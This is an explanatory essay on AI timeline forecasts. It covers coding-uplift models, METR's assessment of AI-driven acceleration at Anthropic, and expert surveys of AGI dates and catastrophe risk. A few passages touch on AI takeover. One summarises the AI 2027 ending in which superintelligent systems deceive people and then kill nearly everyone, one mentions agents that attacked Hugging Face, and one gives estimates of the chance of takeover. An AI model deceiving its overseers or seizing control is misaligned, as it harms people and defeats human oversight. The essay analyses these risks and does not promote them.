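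Forecasters pay special attention to AI research because an AI that does it better can speed up the development of its own successor. Suppose a milestone is three years of normal progress away. If AI doubles the speed of research now and nothing else changes, the milestone arrives in 18 months. If research starts at normal speed but doubles in speed after each year's worth of progress, the three years' worth takes 12, 6 and 3 months, for a total of 21 months, and the next year's worth takes six weeks. A forecast that extends past progress in a straight line would leave out this acceleration. The forecast could still be accurate if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder, and much of the dispute about timelines is over whether progress will accelerate or whether growing difficulty will offset the faster research.

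### Extending the uplift trend

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to rely mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred it to the time horizon because the finish line is easier to place. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so their simple model follows uplift minus one, which is the extra speed that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady interval:

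months to go = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the arrival of an Automated Coder. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which would take about 21 months and end in May 2028. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the uplift would be 2x; if AI did 95 percent, it would be 20x.

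The calculations in the table use different values for Kokotajlo's inputs, and all start from mid-August 2026. The 1.04x and 4x figures come from measurements and surveys that the forecasters considered, and the fuller version of their model typically puts the finish line at 32x. The eight-month doubling time only illustrates slower growth.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
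|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x now, 5 months, 20x) | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Finish line of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Fast case: 4x now, 3.5 months, 20x | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
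| Slow case: 1.04x now, 8 months, 32x | 9.6 | 77 | January 2033 |

In this model, the uplift chosen as the endpoint affects the forecast date least, and raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by only four months. Present uplift matters a great deal when it is low. An engineer might not notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but it changes the date by nearly a year.

The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed grew twelvefold, from 25% to 300%, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time would be too short if the staff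 grew more enthusiastic as the tools became more impressive, but it would not be affected if they exaggerated the extra speed by the same factor each time.

### The fuller model

The simple calculation doesn't account for better AI speeding up the research that improves AI. The group's main tool, the AI Futures Model, includes this feedback by tracking effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms in one measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines progress in effective compute as how much more computing power an older model's developers would have needed, with the algorithms they had, to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

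The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the coding. Faster coding helps researchers run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and so raise effective compute again. AI systems also gradually get better at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste. Experiments need chips as well as programmers, which slows the loop. In August the group added another constraint, that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. This made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely in the simulation.

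The August version dated the arrival of an Automated Coder in three ways: by time horizon, by uplift and by the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him about the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement seems to be weaker evidence than he took it for, because he had supplied the estimates for all three. The group also admitted that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. In February, a simpler related model by Thomas Kwa of METR, with only eight parameters, gave a later date, with 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

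The group published the model's predecessor with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, objects most strongly to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The starting point therefore hardly matters. Growing from 15 minutes to a month of full-time work takes about 28 months, and growing from 15 seconds takes about 36, although the starting horizon is sixty times shorter. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the weaker start would add more than two years.

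Kokotajlo has defended curves of this general kind. He argues that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than a steady exponential. A reader of the group's website, also a physicist, replied that an AI could be far better than people without an infinite horizon, since a person's whole career fits into a few decades. Kokotajlo accepted that a forecaster could reasonably keep the steady exponential and choose a lower threshold, and the newer model allows for that. The reader's point is a good one, because choosing a curve that must reach infinity soon largely determines the forecast date. Uplift reduces the problem, though the group still expects its growth to speed up near the end.

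### A scenario as a yardstick

*AI 2027* itself is a month-by-month story, with the numerical forecasts in supplements. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The details are not presented as likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire in the story. The timing was also faster than two of its authors expected. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

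Forecasters can check a detailed scenario against events before its final date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the quantities tracked in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for 21 months after the scenario's publication would take 32 months, and the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the group had more data and raised its estimate to 70 to 90 percent.

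The overall figure combines very uneven results. In the scenario, the best score on a standard test of fixing software faults rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was months behind the prediction. METR's time horizon was almost exactly on one of the original model's central paths, but well behind the path on a graph the group had shared, which turned out to contain an error. The February figure also depends on the averaging method, rising from 65 to 75 or 84 percent if each prediction counts separately instead of each category.

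The weakest result is the one most relevant to takeover. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own estimate of research uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that much of the 65 percent came from benchmarks and data centres. A member of the group answered that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the explosion in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up research, which neither sales nor data-centre construction measures.

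Grading a forecast is most useful for ruling it out. If benchmarks had stalled in 2025, the scenario would no longer have been a credible guide to 2027. Close agreement in the early months is less informative, because slower forecasts also predicted better coding agents and more spending on chips. The scenario also missed on politics. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this.

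### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland had already distrusted the older model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone while his own median was 2030. After the revision, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

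Three months later both men moved their forecasts earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the new time horizons as the main reason. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier. The August revision, with its new methods, made the dates only slightly earlier.

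The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. It is a higher bar than an Automated Coder because it includes deciding what to study. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028.

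### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The revision was based mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

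The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how capable its models were, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

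METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A new technique can produce a jump even if AI did not help develop it, and Epoch AI had attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Economists have also disputed the role of AI. Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training doesn't fully answer this, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

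Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR described the types of data it had seen but could not publish most of the details. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

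METR also named two weaknesses in its own estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. However, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

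Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing expressly did not rely on observations of current models, so it supports the view that a doubling is coming but gives little support to the claim that one has already happened.

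### From METR's estimate to 2027

If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The AI Futures Project arrived at the same figure and compared it with its model. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

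The group then estimated a new date with several quick methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own uplift gave mid-2028. The group also returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

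The methods are less independent than they look, since nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic. The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small part of a model that had just failed an important test, and it treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. When a reported number is very unlikely under a forecaster's model, either may be wrong, so a cautious forecaster would move only partway toward what the number implies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, did roughly that in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier.

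### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. AI abilities improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, and researchers mostly affect the algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because one part from computing plus three from algorithms makes four, up from two.

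Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experimental computing matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experimental computing)

With computing fixed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and Cotra ends with a rough guess of 10x. She noticed that this was close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, people using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

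By the same formula, if AI really made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. In that case, AI could not explain most of a doubling in the pace of progress.

The best reason to doubt self-reports is an experiment by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. A later METR study found a modest speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less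 willing to take part and risk working without it. Neither study is much evidence about the far better tools of late 2026, but the first shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

METR's surveys give figures in between. In a survey published in May (METR 2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and called the newer polls very weak evidence.

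Uplift can also be estimated from the amount of code produced, which doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents alone gave a typical researcher an uplift above 2x. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him. Overall, the evidence makes an uplift of 2x or more at Anthropic quite plausible by mid-2026. The step from there to 10x in October rests on informal polls, evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and Cotra's calculation, which assumes that AI caused the doubling.

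### What could slow the trend

If AI were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar models should see a similar acceleration. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's report on its own research found AI very valuable to its staff, but found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that month that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in The Random Archivist's *2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior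 executive at Google DeepMind, called RSI a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true if AI is doing a great deal of useful work that only makes up for discoveries getting harder, leaving the measured pace unchanged. Things might also have changed between October and late November. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the results from OpenAI and Google make it more likely that something specific to Anthropic explains part of its doubling.

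A shortage of chips for experiments is the most discussed bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if extra labour has already produced a doubling, the strongest version of this worry is wrong, because under that version the shortage would already have held researchers back. Chips could still become the limit later, which he had always thought more plausible. Some new algorithms might also work only in larger models, in which case progress would wait for larger training runs. METR saw no sign of serious limits from algorithms, computing or data in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Lifland had earlier guessed that shortages of good training data would lengthen timelines a little.

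People could also slow the trend on purpose. Since August the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out the effects of laws, treaties and voluntary restraint. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 25 percent. The overall chance is then 47.5 percent, which is below even odds. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, and signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, said that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition pushes each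 company and country not to slow down alone.

### From a date to a disaster

Even a superhuman AI researcher would take over only if it or its successors also had aims that conflicted with human aims and escaped correction. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are not on track to align such a system. METR's measurements of speed are not evidence for this separate judgement, except that faster progress leaves less time to prove it wrong.

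It is uncertain whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence, and how quickly. Davidson treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Harm could also come before any of these milestones, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near able to replace a company's researchers.

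*AI 2027* has two endings, which share a timeline until late 2027. In one, the company OpenBrain keeps racing. Its AI systems are superintelligent by the end of that year, deceive people until the systems no longer need them, and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control of its AI.

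## What dates and probabilities do experts give?

In December 2024, a large group of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable was 10 percent. In spring 2026, a wider panel of experts gave 2050 as the date for a milestone that excludes physical work. A group of AI safety leaders gave 2033 and put the chance of disaster at 25 percent. Part of this spread comes from how the organisers worded their questions and whom they invited. Nearly all these answers predate the Hugging Face attack and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they don't reflect experts' reactions to either.

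### AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and it changes few questions between rounds, so the series is the best record of how opinion in the field has changed.

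The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Each gives three estimates, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's estimates and averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

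*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares surveys that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The 2016 survey put a 50 percent chance on this happening by 2061, and the 2022 survey by 2060. In autumn 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came to public attention, the date moved forward to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by 2027.

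AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives the new date as 2042. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The basic version of the question has no deadline. The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

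The mean rose by only about two points, which suggests that concern grew modestly even though the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median straight from 5 to 10 percent. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 percent. If a couple of dozen of them had chosen a number below 10, the median would have been below 10 too.

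Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He argues that a non-expert can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that this field doesn't have one. The choice between mean and median therefore matters. Someone with no idea which researcher to believe could weight them all equally, which gives the mean of 18 percent. The median, 10 percent, is the middle researcher's estimate.

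Most respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence quickly. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that milestone, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. Kokotajlo expects a much faster transition, although he measures it from an easier milestone.

The respondents also disagreed about whether slowing AI progress would help. According to Portfolio, in December 2024, 34 percent said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose slower progress and 29 percent chose the current pace. More of them worried about AI spreading false information (83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes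 a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The change may reflect the events of 2026, but much of it could also come from asking different people a different question.

### A tournament and a standing panel

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether discussion would bring their forecasts closer. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams.

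The argument changed few minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts gave a 12 percent chance, and the superforecasters about 2 percent, that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. Excluding the few participants who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of individual answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. News reports often give only one group's figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, puts the tournament's estimate of extinction near 3 percent, which was the experts' figure alone.

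The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the dates for AGI that the panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

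The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but unlike most forecasters' medians, both dates are conditional. Panelists first estimated the chance that, at some time before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and then gave a date assuming that this would happen. The median expert gave the event an 80 percent chance and, if it happened, a 25 percent chance that it would be by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent. By this calculation, the experts reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

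Asking experts what the panel will later say makes a question possible to settle, but the answers are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two differ because a forecaster who was certain that the world would fall short of the rapid scenario could still expect 23 percent of panelists to judge otherwise.

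The experts expect AI to matter a great deal even without AGI. They gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 its effect on society would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier had both raised their estimates, the superforecasters by more.

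### The panel's estimates of harm

The next wave, from 19 May to 10 June, covered serious harm. The smallest event in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters thus thought harm on this scale slightly more likely than the experts did, although in 2022 they had thought extinction much less likely. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

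The institute asked for two sets of estimates for AI catastrophe, using the same threshold of 10 percent of people dying within five years. One set assumed slow progress, with AI only a capable assistant in 2030. The other assumed that by then AI could match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
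|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. To use the table, a reader needs a view about how fast progress will be. Someone who thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would get 6 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the experts also thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause.

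Another group of experts gave much higher figures for the next few years. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts put the chance above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

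NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduces this to a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, which understates how alarming the answers were. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 85 percent, though they overlap a good deal, so the true total would be lower. The LEAP experts' answers, however, imply only about a 15 percent chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The MIT experts could count damage to democracy and privacy, which may explain some of the gap. People who consider 24 dangers one at a time may also give each a higher probability than they would if they had to add up the total.

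### AI safety leaders

The highest group estimates come from people who work on preventing disaster. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in that field, surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

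The respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, and 73 percent expected a 50 percent chance by 2035. They defined AGI differently, as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). This fits Carlsmith's separation of timelines from risk.

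Leaders of the field have usually already concluded that the risk is serious, which is why they chose this work. The summit's organisers acknowledged this and accepted a complaint that they had drawn on a cluster of people with similar views. The 25 percent figure is therefore evidence of what that community believes, and can't be taken as the view of experts in general.

### How wording moves the answers

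AI Impacts has a second way of asking when machines will outperform people. It asks some respondents when to expect "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 they gave even odds of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. In 2024 the even-odds date was 2098, 56 years later than that year's date for all tasks.

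The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is very hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they note that only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. People who get the question about occupations must first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may picture employers actually replacing their staff.

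Thinking of the hardest cases first might produce a more careful answer, or it might just make the obstacles easier to imagine, so neither date is clearly better. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and recommends giving a range, with a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This range summarises the 2023 answers more fairly than 2047 alone.

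A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents are asked for the year by which a milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving. The rest are asked how likely it is to arrive within a set period, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023, those asked for a year gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by about 2040, while those asked for probabilities gave it even odds by about 2057. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, and this produces the headline date of 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

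Estimates of the probability of disaster have been steadier. Besides asking about extinction or disempowerment, AI Impacts has every respondent divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 percent for that outcome in 2016, and the median was the same in 2023.

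Neither wording separates extinction from other outcomes. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But someone who gave 5 percent might have been thinking mainly of a permanent dictatorship, or of a world in which people survive without any say in their future. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction's share of the estimate is unknown and may be low.

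One person's estimates for AI takeover and human extinction can differ widely. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, puts the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would eventually lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Shlegeris's figure for extinction from AI takeover is therefore around 9 percent, and a journalist could accurately report either number as his estimate of doom.

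One version of AI Impacts' question asks specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". No other question in the surveys comes closer to asking about AI takeover. In 2023 the median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question about AI advances of any kind. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but as a group they broke the conjunction rule, much as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did in Istanbul.

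The tournament's organisers found the most extreme effect when they gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave ordinary percentages. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that, to its knowledge, this has happened only once, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would have entered 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The reply is reasonable for the median, but less so for the many answers of 0 and 1 percent, some of which could stand for almost any probability below 1 percent.

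### Which figures can be compared

| Asked | Group | Even odds of milestone | Median chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament's AI experts | Not included here | Extinction by AI by 2100: 3%; AI catastrophe: 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | Not included here | Extinction by AI by 2100: 0.38%; AI catastrophe: 2% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | All tasks: 2047; all occupations: 2116 | Extinction or similar, no deadline: 5% |
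| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | All tasks: 2042; all occupations: 2098 | Extinction or similar, no deadline: 10% |
| Late 2025 | MIT's 272 experts | Not asked | Catastrophic harm by 2030: over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Over 90% of jobs: 2033 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100: 25% |
| April to June 2026 | LEAP experts | Non-physical work: 2050, if before 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100: 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
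| April to May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Non-physical work: 2047, if before 2100 | Not included here |

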